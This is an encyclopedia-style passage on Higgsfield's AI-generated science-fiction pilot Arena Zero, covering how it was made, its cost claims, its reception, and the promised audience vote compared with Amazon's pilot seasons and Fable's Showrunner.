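# Arena Zero and Higgsfield's AI-generated television series

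## Higgsfield and AI-made series before March 2026

Arena Zero is a ten-minute science-fiction pilot, a first episode that tests whether a series is worth producing. All its images and voices come from generative AI. In the story, a character lands in an unknown world and fights opponents from other fictional universes. The video company Higgsfield had the pilot online by late March 2026. On 10 April it announced Arena Zero as the first title of Higgsfield Original Series, the section of its website for AI-made episodes and teasers, which are short trailers for series that do not exist yet. In that announcement, Higgsfield (2026) credited the pilot to the director Aitore Zholdaskali and a four-person team. It also promised that viewers would vote on which pilots became series and that influencers could license their faces to AI productions. The pilot drew attention partly because Hollywood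 was laying people off at the time. According to GamesBeat's *Higgsfield launches crowdsourced AI TV pilot where influencers are AI film stars*, criticism could be sharp because the production used no voice actors or motion capture.

### The company

Alex Mashrabov and Yerzat Dulat founded Higgsfield in 2023. Mashrabov, the chief executive, had sold an earlier company, AI Factory, to Snap for $166 million and then led generative AI there, according to Higgsfield's *Meet the Team*. Dulat came from machine-learning research. Higgsfield has its headquarters in San Francisco, but most of its staff work in Kazakhstan. Mashrabov told a forum in Astana that the company had 63 people in Kazakhstan and 7 in the United States, Astana Hub reported. Higgsfield describes itself in its recruiting notice, *join our team*, as building "out of Almaty", Kazakhstan's largest city.

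Higgsfield's first product, released in April 2024, was Diffuse, a phone app that made personalised videos from selfies, according to the research firm Sacra. In an interview with Asplund, *Alex Mashrabov, CEO of Higgsfield, on orchestrating AI video models*, Mashrabov said the company's consumer app reached a million users in two months but had trouble keeping them. He said the heaviest users were visual-effects artists and marketers, who wanted finer control than a phone allows, so Higgsfield moved to a desktop product and launched it on 31 March 2025.

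What it sells is access to models. A subscriber works on one website with Higgsfield's own models and with those of other companies, among them OpenAI's Sora, Google's Veo, Kuaishou's Kling and ByteDance's Seedance. Higgsfield says it develops both image and video models of its own. The best known are the Soul models, and how far they go beyond still pictures is unclear: NVIDIA, which supplies the company's chips, describes Soul 2 as a video model in one passage of a case study and as a text-to-image model in another, while Higgsfield calls it a photo model. The company also post-trains other developers' models, which means training a finished model further for a particular use. The reliance on outsiders has lasted. Cinema Studio, Higgsfield's filmmaking tool, runs on Seedance 2.5 in its newest version, according to Higgsfield's *How do I use Cinema Studio?*

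Most customers were making advertisements. Hu (2026), in *AI video startup Higgsfield hits $1.3 billion valuation with latest funding*, reported for Reuters that social media marketers accounted for about 85% of the platform's use. The annual run rate, which is current revenue projected over a full year, was $200 million. Mashrabov told Asplund that such customers could cut the price of a minute of video for commercials from perhaps $100,000 to $500, though this is the seller's own estimate.

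### How a scene gets made

A video model takes a written prompt, often with a picture attached, and returns a clip a few seconds long, so an episode has to be assembled from many clips. Each run that produces an image or a clip is called a generation. Google's Veo 3 returns eight-second clips. At that length, ten minutes of film needs at least 75 clips, and more once an editor trims them. *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (Liu, Dontcheva and Li, 2026), which drew on online tutorials and creators inside Adobe, found that even a simple short video often takes three to five separate programs to make.

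One creator they describe began with a script, often drafted with a language model, and broke it into scenes. For each scene he wrote a long prompt covering the setting, character, tone and camera. Another began by making pictures of her characters with an image model, which typically took three to five hours. She then attached the pictures to later prompts as references for the characters' faces.

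The user next makes a still for each shot. In its guide to Cinema Studio, Higgsfield calls this the "hero frame" and advises users to perfect it before animating it, because it sets the lighting, the composition and the character's looks. The user picks a simulated camera, lens, focal length and aperture, describes the scene, generates a batch of images and keeps one. A video model then animates that still. The user sets the length of the clip and up to three camera movements, such as a pan to the right combined with a tilt upwards. The user can also supply an opening and a closing frame and have the model generate the motion between them.

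Filmmakers traditionally add voices, sound effects and music afterwards, using recordings or separate audio models, though Cinema Studio 3.0 and later models like it can generate sound in the same pass as the picture. Editors then assemble the clips much as they would filmed footage. *Map2Video* (2025) surveyed 34 filmmakers who used AI tools at every stage, and their workflows included finishing in conventional editing software such as Premiere Pro or DaVinci Resolve.

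Much of the labour in making AI video is choosing and rejecting results. For *Designing with Cinematic Language*, He, Yu and colleagues (2026) interviewed six experienced filmmakers and four design students about their work with AI video. When a result wasn't what they intended, they rewrote the prompt or swapped the references and generated again. One director could spend "an entire afternoon generating variations" to get a single scene right. The interviewees reported that prompts controlled shot size fairly well but gave them weak control over camera angle, composition and where the camera stood in relation to the characters. The sample was small, and none of the interviewees listed Higgsfield among their tools, but several used Kling, one of the models Higgsfield resells.

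### Keeping one face from shot to shot

A series needs character consistency, meaning the same face, body and clothes from one generated shot to the next, for whole episodes, while an advertisement may need it for only half a minute. Higgsfield's *How to Turn Your Photo Into a Consistent AI Persona* (2026) explains that most generators process each prompt independently, carrying nothing over from the last image. Countless faces fit the words "tall woman with dark hair and brown eyes", so a second run produces a different woman. A reference picture helps, but it shows her from one angle in one light, and the resemblance weakens when a scene differs too much from either.

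Academic tests found the same failure. According to *FilmWeaver* (2025), models in late 2025 did well on single shots but struggled to keep characters and backgrounds consistent across several. *UnityShots* (2026) found that in two of the systems it compared, hairline, clothing and skin tone drifted from the reference portrait starting with the second shot, and that this drift was the main failure in sequences of six or more shots. Kling made the best-looking single shots but lost consistency when the camera angle changed. Viewers notice such changes quickly because, according to *GroundShot* (2026), they compare each later appearance of a character with the first clear one.

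All three papers also propose a remedy, which gives their authors a reason to show how bad the problem can be without it. But creators in Liu and colleagues' study complained of the same problem, and one repeated the full description of setting and character in every prompt to reduce it. Liu and colleagues doubt that better models alone will fix it. They argue that a long story also needs a record of its characters, styles and relationships that carries over from scene to scene, and that a few reference images do not provide one.

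AI video systems have made progress on short sequences. *PersonaShot* (2026) tested nine systems on the same scenes. Seedance kept two characters recognisable through a three-shot dialogue, while another system replaced one of the characters with a vase. A ten-minute episode is much longer, with 75 or more shots.

Higgsfield offers several tools for keeping characters consistent. One of them, Soul ID, learns the face of one real person. The user uploads at least 20 photographs (Higgsfield earlier asked for ten) and waits three to five minutes. The Soul 2.0 image model can then apply that face to whatever the user asks for. Users can get a similar result by training a LoRA, a small add-on that adapts an image model to one subject, but that takes a prepared dataset and some technical work. Higgsfield's *Mastering AI Character Consistency in Video and Images* acknowledges that unusual angles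 and extreme styles can still cause small drift. A larger limit for filmmakers is that Soul ID works on images and does not extend to video on its own, so whether the face stays consistent when a still is animated depends on the video model.

Higgsfield's Soul Cast generates synthetic performers, AI-made characters who look like human actors but depict no real person. Users choose from menus that include genre, era, archetype, build and outfit. Higgsfield's *What is Soul Cast?* gives the example of a stocky, scarred male detective in his forties for a film set in 1940s Chicago. Each performer comes with a generated backstory, and for $5 a customer can reserve the face so that nobody else can use it, according to Higgsfield's *Soul cast* page. Higgsfield promises that the face will stay the same across angles and lighting, in both video and stills, but offers no measurements there to support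 this.

The performers appear in Cinema Studio 2.0, the workspace that Higgsfield (2026) announced on 26 February. It renders up to 16 versions of a shot for the price of one generation, and a new editor lets the user adjust a run of shots as a sequence. Having more versions gives a filmmaker a better chance of finding one in which a face matches the other shots, though it doesn't stop faces from drifting.

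### *On This Day... 1776*

The prominent AI series *On This Day... 1776* appeared two months before Arena Zero. It retells the American Revolution in short episodes, each timed to the 250th anniversary of the event it covers. Primordial Soup, the AI studio of *Black Swan* director Darren Aronofsky, made it with Time Studios, Google DeepMind and Salesforce. The first two episodes, with images from Google's Veo, went up on YouTube on 29 January 2026, according to Bubbleblabber's *On This Day… 1776 Launches From Darren Aronofsky*. People did much of the remaining work. The makers' press release, quoted in PetaPixel's *Darren Aronofsky Debuts AI-Generated Series on the American Revolution* (2026), listed unionised voice actors and an original score.

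The reviews were harsh. The A.V. Club's *Darren Aronofsky, Google DeepMind, and Salesforce proudly present an AI-merican Revolution* found "waxen characters" and repetitive camera movements in the trailer alone. Angie Han of The Hollywood Reporter, quoted in Futurism's *Slop Begets Slop*, concluded that "slop is slop", however much money and care had gone into it. "Slop" is a common insult for low-grade AI content.

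Some of this was hostility to AI in general, but many of the complaints were specific. The Guardian's review, *Requiem for a film-maker*, said the wrinkles on the old men's faces "keep shifting in colour and depth", which is drift within a single shot. It also objected to how often the characters appeared from behind, an angle that avoids the need to generate a face. The New Republic's *The Revolutionary Crappiness of Darren Aronofsky’s On This Day … 1776* complained of twitching heads, mouths out of sync with the voices, and cutting so fast that viewers rarely learned where a scene took place. Its critic also struggled to see what AI had let the filmmakers do that they could not have done otherwise.

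nss magazine's *The first AI-made series is terrible* found only the dialogue convincing, and real actors had performed it. Arena Zero would use generated voices and run about twice as long as these episodes.

### The Action Contest

On 18 March 2026 Higgsfield published the results of its Action Contest, which had invited users to make an action scene with its tools. The contest received 8,752 submissions from 139 countries. The $500,000 in prizes went to 23 entries: $150,000, $100,000 and $50,000 for the top three, and $10,000 each for 20 honourable mentions. Muhannad Nassar in Detroit and Simon Meyer in Germany, who had never met in person, made the winning entry, *GRANDMA vs WASP*. The brothers Ash and Aram Gevorkyan made *SCRATCH*, which came third, in five days.

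India supplied the most entries, 1,805, or about a fifth of the total. The United States followed with 1,041, well ahead of Germany (278), France (230), Italy (228), Brazil (212) and the United Kingdom (196). More than half of the entries came from outside these seven countries. Higgsfield took the figures as a sign that high-end production was spreading beyond the established studio centres and to independents, according to its release *The Largest AI Film Competition Highlights Emerging Trends in Global AI Filmmaking* (2026).

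The published data are too limited to support that claim. Higgsfield promised demographic data on the entrants but published only their countries, not their ages, their professions or how many had made a film before. The people behind the top three films had relevant experience. Shestak Nikolay, who came second with *CUPID*, was an established actor and filmmaker, Meyer and Ash Gevorkyan were directors, and Aram Gevorkyan was a visual-effects artist. The jury was not fully independent, since it included Secret Level, a studio that had built one of its own trailers in Cinema Studio. Because entrants submitted single action scenes, the contest showed that thousands of people could and would make something short with these tools, but it did not test whether anyone could make a full episode.

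Gadgetbyte Nepal's *Higgsfield is here with AI film streaming platform* reported that Higgsfield opened Original Series in the same month. The company made its contests the route onto the platform for outsiders, and promised that the best entrants in future rounds would get sponsored production and a place beside its own titles.

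## The release and making of Arena Zero, March and April 2026

Arena Zero was on Higgsfield's website at least two weeks before the press release that announced it. The earliest dated mention of the launch is *Higgsfield just dropped Original Series*, a creator's post on the freelancer site Contra that was online by 23 March 2026. Gadgetbyte Nepal reviewed the episode on 26 March. In an undated launch post, Higgsfield presented Arena Zero as the start of the new section, so the episode and the section probably went online together, on or shortly before 23 March.

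Higgsfield followed with a press release on 10 April, writing that it was "debuting" the pilot and linking the news to the company's first anniversary, apparently counted from the launch of its desktop product on 31 March 2025. GamesBeat also reported it as a debut. Little in the release was new. The Contra post had already mentioned an audience vote, and Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer had doubted that anyone could yet license a face.

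Higgsfield summed up the plot in a single sentence. *5 Steps to Create Your Own Arena Zero AI Short Film*, a blog post by VO3 AI, which sells a competing video generator, gives a fuller account. The hero is a broke gamer who accidentally arrives in an intergalactic arena, where most of the episode takes place, and has to fight for Earth's survival. The premise belongs to isekai, a popular genre of Japanese animation in which an ordinary person ends up in another world.

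Setting nearly everything in one place also suits the technology, since the makers have fewer backgrounds to keep consistent. VO3 AI's summary agrees with Higgsfield's and is probably right, but the post it appears in is a sales pitch and not reliable throughout. The post credits the success of Arena Zero partly to releasing it episode by episode while viewers voted on what came next, but Higgsfield had released only one episode.

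### The director

Aitore Zholdaskali is a filmmaker from Kazakhstan who started in music videos. He first drew notice with a video for the band Qonyratbay Fam, according to *Aitore Zholdaskali*, his biography on the International Film Festival Rotterdam (IFFR) website. His web series *Sheker* (2020) reached millions of viewers in the former Soviet countries and won the short and web drama category at the Asia Contents Awards in South Korea, according to *Sicko* (2026), a press kit from Loco Films, the French company that sells his latest film abroad. He then co-directed the feature *Shulamah*.

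His first feature as sole director was *Auru* (internationally titled *Sicko*). It follows a young couple in Almaty who are deep in debt and fake a terminal illness to collect donations. Two days before the Kazakh release on 13 November 2025, the culture ministry demanded cuts. The authorities also raised the age rating from 18 to 21, which limited screenings to between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. According to Loco Films, the film still earned 517 million tenge (about $1 million) in its first week, beating the previous national record of 445 million.

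Rachel Pronger, writing for the Rotterdam festival, called *Auru* "supremely confident". A reviewer for the Kazakh news site Orda.kz thought that its storylines never merged and that the material might have made two or three better films, but praised the visual style and saw many references to genre classics.

Higgsfield's press release introduced Zholdaskali as a "SXSW and Rotterdam-selected filmmaker". Both festivals selected *Sicko*, a live-action film that had its international premiere in Rotterdam on 1 February 2026, less than two months before Arena Zero appeared. The SXSW selection was for SXSW London, an offshoot of the better-known Texas festival, which lists the screening for 6 June, after Arena Zero's release. These credentials are real and show that an experienced director made the pilot, but they are not evidence of the quality of his work with AI.

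### From stills to moving pictures

Higgsfield credits the pilot to Zholdaskali's "four-person team" but doesn't name the others or make clear whether he is one of the four. Its launch post credits the company's own creative team, so at least some of the four were probably Higgsfield staff. Two directors of *Hell Grind*, a later Higgsfield production, told pjace, a filmmaker who runs an AI studio, that Arena Zero was their previous work. Their comments appear in pjace's newsletter *You're using Seedance 2.0 wrong (try this massive time-saver instead)*.

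When GamesBeat asked how much of the work people had done, Higgsfield answered that human effort went into pre-production, meaning the story and the scenarios. It said it had used no voice actors and no motion capture, which records a performer's movements to drive a digital character. Higgsfield did not mention the work that comes after generation. Somebody had to look through thousands of results, choose among them and cut the chosen ones into a ten-minute story. Higgsfield has not described this work for *Arena Zero* as it has for *Hell Grind*, where a lead editor assembled the sequences that each director sent in, and the team then matched the colours and added film grain in conventional editing software.

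It did name one tool, Soul Cinema, and said that the team used it for more than 5,000 generations to build the characters and environments. Soul Cinema makes still pictures. Matamoros introduced it as a photo model in *Soul Cinema Preview*, published on Higgsfield's blog on 4 March, and recommended it for close-ups. The user writes a prompt and can add a colour palette and a Soul ID character. According to Higgsfield's *How do I use Soul Cinema?*, attaching a reference picture disables the prompt. A user therefore can't show the model a character's picture and describe a new scene for that character in the same run. To reuse a face, the user has to train a Soul ID character specifically for Soul Cinema or use a second image model.

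A different model must have animated the stills, but Higgsfield did not name it in the launch post or the press release. The main candidates are Kling and Seedance. Matamoros suggested pairing Soul Cinema with Kling 3.0, and the help page recommends either Kling or Seedance. Higgsfield used Seedance 2.0 soon afterwards for a trailer called *Zephyr*, which it explained in a guide published by 8 April.

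The video model behind Arena Zero remains unknown, but the order of posts on the company's blog gives a slight reason to think it was Kling. On 3 April, Higgsfield listed its overview of Seedance 2.0 above the Original Series post among its new releases, which suggests that Seedance reached customers later. But the list was not strictly chronological, since the older Soul 2.0 model was at the top. When Seedance arrived, Higgsfield restricted it to customers with verified business email addresses, a restriction that would not have applied to its own staff.

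The *Zephyr* guide is the closest thing to a production record, because it covers work with the same image tool within weeks of the pilot. The trailer features five women who pilot giant fighting machines. For each woman, the directors ran one prompt repeatedly in Soul Cinema until they had a face they liked. They made her outfit in a separate picture, merged the two with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image model, and used the result as a reference every time she appeared. They also made stills of the ruined city, the monster and the machines before moving to Seedance, where their prompts described the camera's movement, the character's mood and sometimes a line of dialogue. For a dance scene, they generated the song first and uploaded it so that the model could fit the movement to the beat.

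Arena Zero may well have been made in a similar way, at least up to the animation. How the team made the voices is less certain. The *Hell Grind* team put a one-sentence description of each character's voice into every prompt, and Seedance 2.0 produced the speech along with the picture. If the Arena Zero team used a different model for the animation, it may have needed a different method for the voices.

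Higgsfield did not publish a schedule either. Soul Cinema's preview version came out on 4 March, and Matamoros promised the full version for the following week. If the team got the model when the public did, it made all its pictures in roughly three weeks. But the team could easily have had access earlier, since Higgsfield develops the model in-house.

VO3 AI's post gives a much shorter time, four people in four days, without a source. That would be 16 person-days of work, with each person making about 310 generations a day, or one every two minutes for ten hours. Several generations can run at once, so the pace is not impossible, but it would have left very little time for writing, choosing and editing. By the time of the *Hell Grind* interview, pjace had grown tired of such stories. He wrote that they were hurting studios like his, and gave the example of a major client who had just asked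 him for an advertisement in "a few days".

### What 5,000 generations amounts to

Ten minutes is 600 seconds, so 5,000 generations works out at a little over eight for each finished second. The number per shot depends on how long the shots are, which Higgsfield hasn't published. If the average shot lasts three seconds, the episode has 200 shots and the team ran 25 generations for each. Other assumptions change the result considerably:

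| Average shot length (assumed) | Shots in ten minutes | Generations per shot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 300 | 17 |
| 3 seconds | 200 | 25 |
| 5 seconds | 120 | 42 |
| 8 seconds | 75 | 67 |

It is unclear what Higgsfield counted, so the last column can't be read as the number of attempts the AI needed to get a shot right. The press release attributes the 5,000 generations to Soul Cinema. If that is literally true, all of them were stills, and the number of video clips is unknown. Many of the stills would have been used to design characters and places before work began on any particular shot. If Higgsfield instead counted stills and clips together, the video model made fewer than 25 attempts per three-second shot.

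The count is also unclear because one run of Soul Cinema can return up to four pictures. The team may have had as many as 20,000 pictures to look through if Higgsfield counted runs, or done as few as 1,250 runs if it counted pictures.

Arena Zero's 5,000 generations look unremarkable beside the rejection rates reported for Higgsfield's other productions. The directors of *Hell Grind* told pjace that they kept the best three or four cuts from every 20 generations, or one cut for every five to seven. At that rate, 200 shots would take between 1,000 and about 1,350 video generations, leaving most of the 5,000 for stills. The comparison is loose because the directors generated 15-second Seedance segments, each of which can contain several cuts. For *Zephyr*, Higgsfield reported using almost a hundred generations in the trailer and rejecting hundreds more, which is at least two rejected for each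 one used.

The ratios also don't measure cost. The cost of the video can be roughly estimated, though the available price may be for the wrong model. Higgsfield sold Seedance 2.0 at $0.30 per second of output, sound included, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If all 5,000 generations had been eight-second clips at that price, they would have totaled 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours of footage, and cost $12,000. The 600 seconds that viewers see would account for $180 of that.

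The real computing bill was probably lower, because stills generally cost less than video and Higgsfield does not have to pay its own retail prices. Wages could easily have been the larger expense. Four people paid $1,000 a week each would also cost $12,000 over three weeks, but Higgsfield has not published their pay or how long they took.

### The $100 million claim

In March, according to Gadgetbyte Nepal, Higgsfield promoted Arena Zero by claiming to have saved $100 million. This account is second-hand, so the exact wording of the claim is uncertain. The claim does not appear in the launch post or the April press release. VO3 AI repeated the number more loosely, writing that the episode had "No $100 million budget".

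Gadgetbyte Nepal's reviewer called the saving a marketing strategy and objected that Higgsfield had not said what the episode cost, how many people made it or how long it took. The press release two weeks later disclosed the team of four and the 5,000 generations. At the time of the review, Higgsfield had published neither the episode's cost nor the cost it was comparing it with. The reviewer put the going rate for AI video at $300 to $400 for a clip of less than a minute. Ten minutes at that rate would cost at least $3,000 to $4,000.

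The conventional cost implied by Higgsfield's claim is the larger problem. Mashrabov had told Asplund that conventional production cost $100,000 a minute, so ten minutes would cost $1 million. Even if the AI version had cost nothing, it would have saved only a hundredth of the $100 million Higgsfield claimed. Saving that much on ten minutes requires a conventional cost of at least $10 million a minute. At that rate, a two-hour film would cost $1.2 billion, far more than any studio has spent on one.

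A kinder reading, closer to VO3 AI's wording, is that the episode looks like something from a $100 million film. That would be an opinion about its appearance, which viewers can judge for themselves. The difference between $100 million and the episode's actual cost would not be a saving, because nobody was going to spend that much on a ten-minute pilot.

Only weeks earlier, in a statement that PiunikaWeb (2026) published in February, Higgsfield's chief executive admitted that the company had made mistakes and that its external communications had not always kept pace with its values. He promised "a more disciplined approach". Higgsfield's main account on X was suspended at the time, and the company said that X had not explained why.

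### One pilot and nine teasers

Higgsfield's launch materials give inconsistent counts of the titles released. The launch post mentions twelve trailers in one place and ten pilots in another, but names only four of the titles: *Bucket List*, *Misfortune*, *Mother Trucker* and *Vermin Control Unit*. The press release lists Arena Zero and nine teasers, adding *Buddy*, *Dinoforce*, *Spit & Glow*, *Tails of Steel* and *Viking Courier* to those four. The "ten pilots" are probably Arena Zero and the nine teasers, although only Arena Zero was an episode. The figure of twelve trailers has no obvious explanation. Higgsfield was also promoting *Zephyr* in early April, but adding it to the nine listed teasers would make only ten.

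Higgsfield called Original Series the "first complete AI streaming platform" and described it as a home for full episodes, but at launch it had only one, which was ten minutes long. The company also wrote that Arena Zero had settled the question of whether AI can produce real cinematic work. The press release includes no viewing figures for the pilot. It reports more than 4 billion views for AI content across all of Higgsfield's channels.

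### First reactions

Gadgetbyte Nepal, a technology site, published the only known independent review from the first weeks, a short article. The reviewer liked the story and thought the picture was high quality, with plenty of action and effects. The reviewer wrote that someone who doesn't watch films constantly could not tell whether the makers had used AI or ordinary animation software. The main character's audio was the weak point, but the reviewer was willing to forgive that in a first attempt. The episode reminded some viewers of the web series *Video Game High School*, and the reviewer thought it resembled the Marvel film *Thor: Ragnarok*.

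The complaint about the audio contrasts with one critic's verdict on *On This Day... 1776*, that only the dialogue, spoken by real actors, was convincing. Two brief judgements on very different productions prove little, but both suggest that generated speech was a weakness.

VO3 AI's post also praised Arena Zero's look, pacing and consistent characters, but it offers readers a tool for making something similar, so its author had a reason to talk up the excitement. GamesBeat gave no verdict on the episode. *1776*, by contrast, had drawn reviews from several major publications within weeks. With so few reviews of Arena Zero, its quality is still largely an open question, particularly whether the faces stay consistent over ten minutes.

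GamesBeat focused more on jobs and the layoffs in Hollywood, and published a prepared statement from Zholdaskali, who said that "technology won't replace talent". In his view, AI rewards people who understand storytelling, rhythm and emotion, and exposes those who don't.

That is a plausible defence of directors, but a weaker one of the actors and crew whose work the pilot did without. Other parts of the statement support GamesBeat's worry. Zholdaskali said that AI "removes intermediaries between an idea and its execution" and makes possible projects that "once required entire teams and significant resources". He had worked with such a team only months before on *Sicko*, for which Loco Films' press kit credits four lead actors, four producers, two screenwriters and a cinematographer. In the press release for Arena Zero, Higgsfield named only the director.

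## The audience vote on which pilots become series

Higgsfield called Arena Zero an "Industry-First Crowdsourced AI TV Pilot" in the headline of its April press release. Higgsfield's own creative team made the pilot, although crowdsourcing usually means getting work, ideas or money from a large number of outsiders. The company offered the public a say in greenlighting, the decision to pay for the production of a film or series. Viewers would choose among teasers that Higgsfield had already finished, and could later submit their own pilots.

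### The promised steps

Higgsfield said viewers would watch and vote on the titles on its Original Series page, and that their votes would "decide which pilots get developed into full series". It would then help the winners with "full-scale production" and distribute the finished series on Original Series and social media. Mashrabov presented this as a way around "traditional gatekeepers".

It isn't clear what help the winners would get. Higgsfield promised them "support and promotion" in its press release, but GamesBeat, whose article otherwise follows the release closely, reported "funding and promotion". The difference matters to an outsider with a pilot, because support could mean free use of Higgsfield's tools, while funding would also pay people's wages. GamesBeat had put questions to the company and may have learned more than the release contained, or its writer may have paraphrased.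 Neither version gives an amount.

It is also unclear whether Arena Zero was on the ballot. The press release lists it with the nine teasers and then invites people to vote on "these concepts", so the pilot may have been a candidate for a series too. Higgsfield's launch post, however, mentions the vote only in connection with the trailers.

Higgsfield also offered open submissions, writing in April that the platform would "soon" let anyone create and pitch a pilot for the community to greenlight. It gave no date and did not say whether open submissions would replace or run alongside its contests, the existing route for outsiders.

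### Missing rules

Neither the launch post nor the press release explains who could vote, how often, or until when. Higgsfield set no minimum number of votes and did not commit to making a series from the teaser with the most votes. If the voting page gave any rules, neither the company's announcements nor GamesBeat's article repeated them.

Who made the final decision is unknown. Higgsfield's wording implies that the votes were binding. But with no deadline or threshold, the company could delay a decision indefinitely, and unless it published the vote totals, outsiders could not check whether it had followed them.

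Higgsfield later wrote detailed voting rules for its August film festival. The rules limited voting to paying subscribers, reserved the right to exclude manipulated votes, and let the audience decide one of the fourteen prizes (Higgsfield, 2026). Higgsfield's creative team chose the shortlist without using vote counts, although the company had earlier promised places on it to up to 50 of the films with the most community support.

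### Results by December 2026

A search on 6 December 2026 found no vote counts, no teaser that had become a series, no second episode of Arena Zero, and no outside pilot that Higgsfield had accepted through open submissions.

Original Series became less prominent on Higgsfield's website. On 2 May, the front page still linked to it. In a site index from late July, Higgsfield described the section as a hub for "Higgsfield-produced or showcased series" and did not mention voting or submissions. By 2 December, the main menu included short dramas and contests but not Original Series, though the section may still have existed elsewhere on the site.

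Higgsfield kept making films. On 24 October its front page, titled *The most advanced AI video model*, showed eight projects credited to Higgsfield Studio, but not Arena Zero or any of the nine teasers. Two of the eight, *Hell Grind* and *Zephyr: Special*, had familiar names, but the press release had listed neither *Hell Grind* nor *Zephyr* among the titles up for a vote. As far as outsiders can tell, Higgsfield chose its later projects itself.

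The vote had most likely not produced a series by early December. Higgsfield had publicised the total number of entries in its Action Contest, and it would have had good reason to announce a series that its audience had chosen. The vote may still have taken place. Higgsfield may have counted the votes privately, or dropped the idea after a poor turnout.

### Does a vote make greenlighting safer?

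In the press release, Higgsfield claimed that its model "de-risks greenlighting" because a series would have a following before anyone made a full episode. The risk is that a producer pays for a whole series that few people watch. A vote could plausibly reduce that risk. If hardly anyone votes for a teaser, the producer can drop it at little cost, and people who voted for the winner may feel some stake in it and come back to watch.

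How much the vote helps depends on whether voters resemble the eventual audience. Voters select themselves, and these voters found the ballot on the website of a company that sells video tools. Social media marketers accounted for most of the platform's use, and they may well admire a difficult shot in a series they would never follow. Voting for a teaser also takes only a second or two, far less than the hours it takes to watch a series.

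A good teaser is weak evidence that a series will be good. It can show the premise and the look, but not whether the writers can sustain a story. AI-made teasers may be especially likely to make a series look better than it will be, because the makers need only a handful of good shots and can largely avoid having to keep a character's face consistent through a whole episode.

Suppose that 10,000 people each vote for one of three teasers, and that Higgsfield then makes all three series. For simplicity, only people who voted for a series watch it. The numbers are invented:

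| Teaser | Votes | Voters who watch episode 1 | Viewers who return for episode 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | 2,000 (40%) | 200 (10%) |
| B | 3,000 | 1,500 (50%) | 600 (40%) |
| C | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 900 (75%) |

Teaser A wins the vote easily, perhaps because it has the best explosions, and its first episode draws the largest audience. But nine in ten of those viewers don't come back, so a producer who followed the vote would have paid for the series with the fewest returning viewers. By the second episode, C has more than four times as many viewers as A.

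Real votes might predict viewing much better than this, but the producer would not normally find out, because the losing series never get made. To test the method, Higgsfield would have to make some of them and compare their audiences with the winner's. It could do this more easily than a conventional studio if its productions are as cheap as it claims. It could also skip the vote, release two ten-minute episodes of each of several titles, and count how many viewers return for the second.

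### Amazon's pilot seasons

The public had voted on pilots before 2026. In June 2000, Cartoon Network held an online poll on which of its cartoon pilots should become series. The closest precedent for Higgsfield's scheme is the public "pilot seasons" that Amazon Studios, the retailer's film and television arm, ran from 2013.

Amazon also took open submissions. It began inviting scripts in November 2010 and by May 2013 had received more than 15,000 for films and 3,600 for series pilots, according to Amazon (2013). That month, after showing the pilots to customers, it ordered its first five series: the comedies *Alpha House* and *Betas*, and the children's shows *Annebots*, *Creative Galaxy* and *Tumbleaf*. Garry Trudeau, the creator of *Alpha House*, joked that he had survived a "harrowing exercise in online democracy". In February 2014, Amazon put another ten pilots online, free to watch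 (Amazon, 2014).

Viewers of Amazon's pilots filled in short surveys, mostly rating things from best to worst, and could write a review on a version of Amazon's usual customer form, according to *Populist or Prestige?* (2014), an essay on the media-studies blog Antenna. Amazon used the slogan "Call the Shots" but never disclosed how much viewers' opinions counted. It called the feedback "very influential" but not "as simple as American Idol", the singing contest in which viewers vote for the winner.

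Antenna considered this a manipulative form of crowdsourcing whose main purpose was branding. Amazon could not yet match Netflix's expensive, star-led dramas, so it presented itself as the studio that listened to its customers. Its executives talked less about participation once its shows had bigger names and budgets. Higgsfield had a similar incentive, since even if no series comes of it, a vote brings people to a website that sells subscriptions.

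Amazon also had better evidence than a vote on teasers can provide. Its viewers had seen full pilots, and it weighed what customers watched as well as how they voted, according to *Crowdsourcing at Amazon*, a Harvard course essay. Two of its biggest hits, *Transparent* and *Mozart in the Jungle*, came out of pilot season. So good series can emerge from a process that includes public feedback, but the audience doesn't deserve all the credit, because Amazon made the final choice.

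The process ended during a change of management. Studio head Roy Price left in October 2017 amid allegations of sexual misconduct. By December, Amazon had dropped all three series in its latest pilot season and was moving towards bigger productions with international appeal, according to *Amid Regime Change, Amazon Nixes All Three Series From Latest Pilot Season* (Tubefilter, 2017). Amazon closed open submissions on 30 June 2018. A month later, the new studio head, Jennifer Salke, announced that Amazon had set public voting aside and would rely on its own testing and "some user data", according to *Amazon’s ‘Pilot Season’ Practice Officially Ends* (Corbett, 2018).

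Another executive, Albert Cheng, gave the practical reason that making a pilot first and the rest of the season later took too long. VideoNuze's *Amazon stops asking viewers to vote on Prime Video pilots* gives the example of *The Marvelous Mrs. Maisel*, whose pilot came out in March 2017 and whose full first season followed in November.

Generative AI should shorten that wait, which is probably the best argument for trying a public vote again. A small team that can make an episode in weeks could deliver a winning series while voters still remember the teaser. But no series had followed by 6 December 2026, almost eight months after Higgsfield's press release. That is about as long as the wait for *Maisel*.

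### Showrunner

Amazon's pilots were conventional productions, so Higgsfield could still have been first with a crowdsourced AI pilot. Showrunner, from the San Francisco company Fable Studio, is a closer rival. It opened for limited testing in May 2024 with ten mostly animated shows, including *Exit Valley*, a *South Park*-style satire of the technology industry. Users type a description of an episode and the software generates it. Fable's chief executive, Edward Saatchi, claimed that 15 words were enough to generate 10 to 20 minutes of video, ETCentric reported.

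Fable promised to add the best user-made episodes, chosen by a jury, to its official catalogue. Their makers would get a lump sum, plus a share of the revenue if a streaming service picked up the show, according to *Fable Studio Launches Generative AI TV Show Production Platform* (2024). By the launch, about 100 people had taken part and 50,000 were on the waiting list.

Early reactions to the quality of *Exit Valley* were poor. A Gizmodo reviewer, quoted in Tubefilter's *Showrunner is a new streaming platform filled with AI-generated content* (2024), found the show "barely animated" and its jokes hard to follow. Amazon still bought a stake of undisclosed size in Fable in July 2025, according to TheWrap's *Amazon Invests in Fable, Company Behind ‘Netflix of AI’ Streaming Platform*. By then users could put themselves into scenes of *Exit Valley* or extend the show with their own scenes and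 episodes, according to ETCentric's *Amazon Invests in Fable, Creator of the ‘Showrunner’ AI App*.

Showrunner was crowdsourced in the ordinary sense, since it was accepting episodes made by outsiders almost two years before Higgsfield promised to accept outside pilots. Showrunner did not let the public choose the winners, so Higgsfield may have been the first company to announce a public vote on AI-made pilots, which is a much narrower claim than its headline suggests.

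## From a ten-minute pilot to the feature film Hell Grind, April to June 2026

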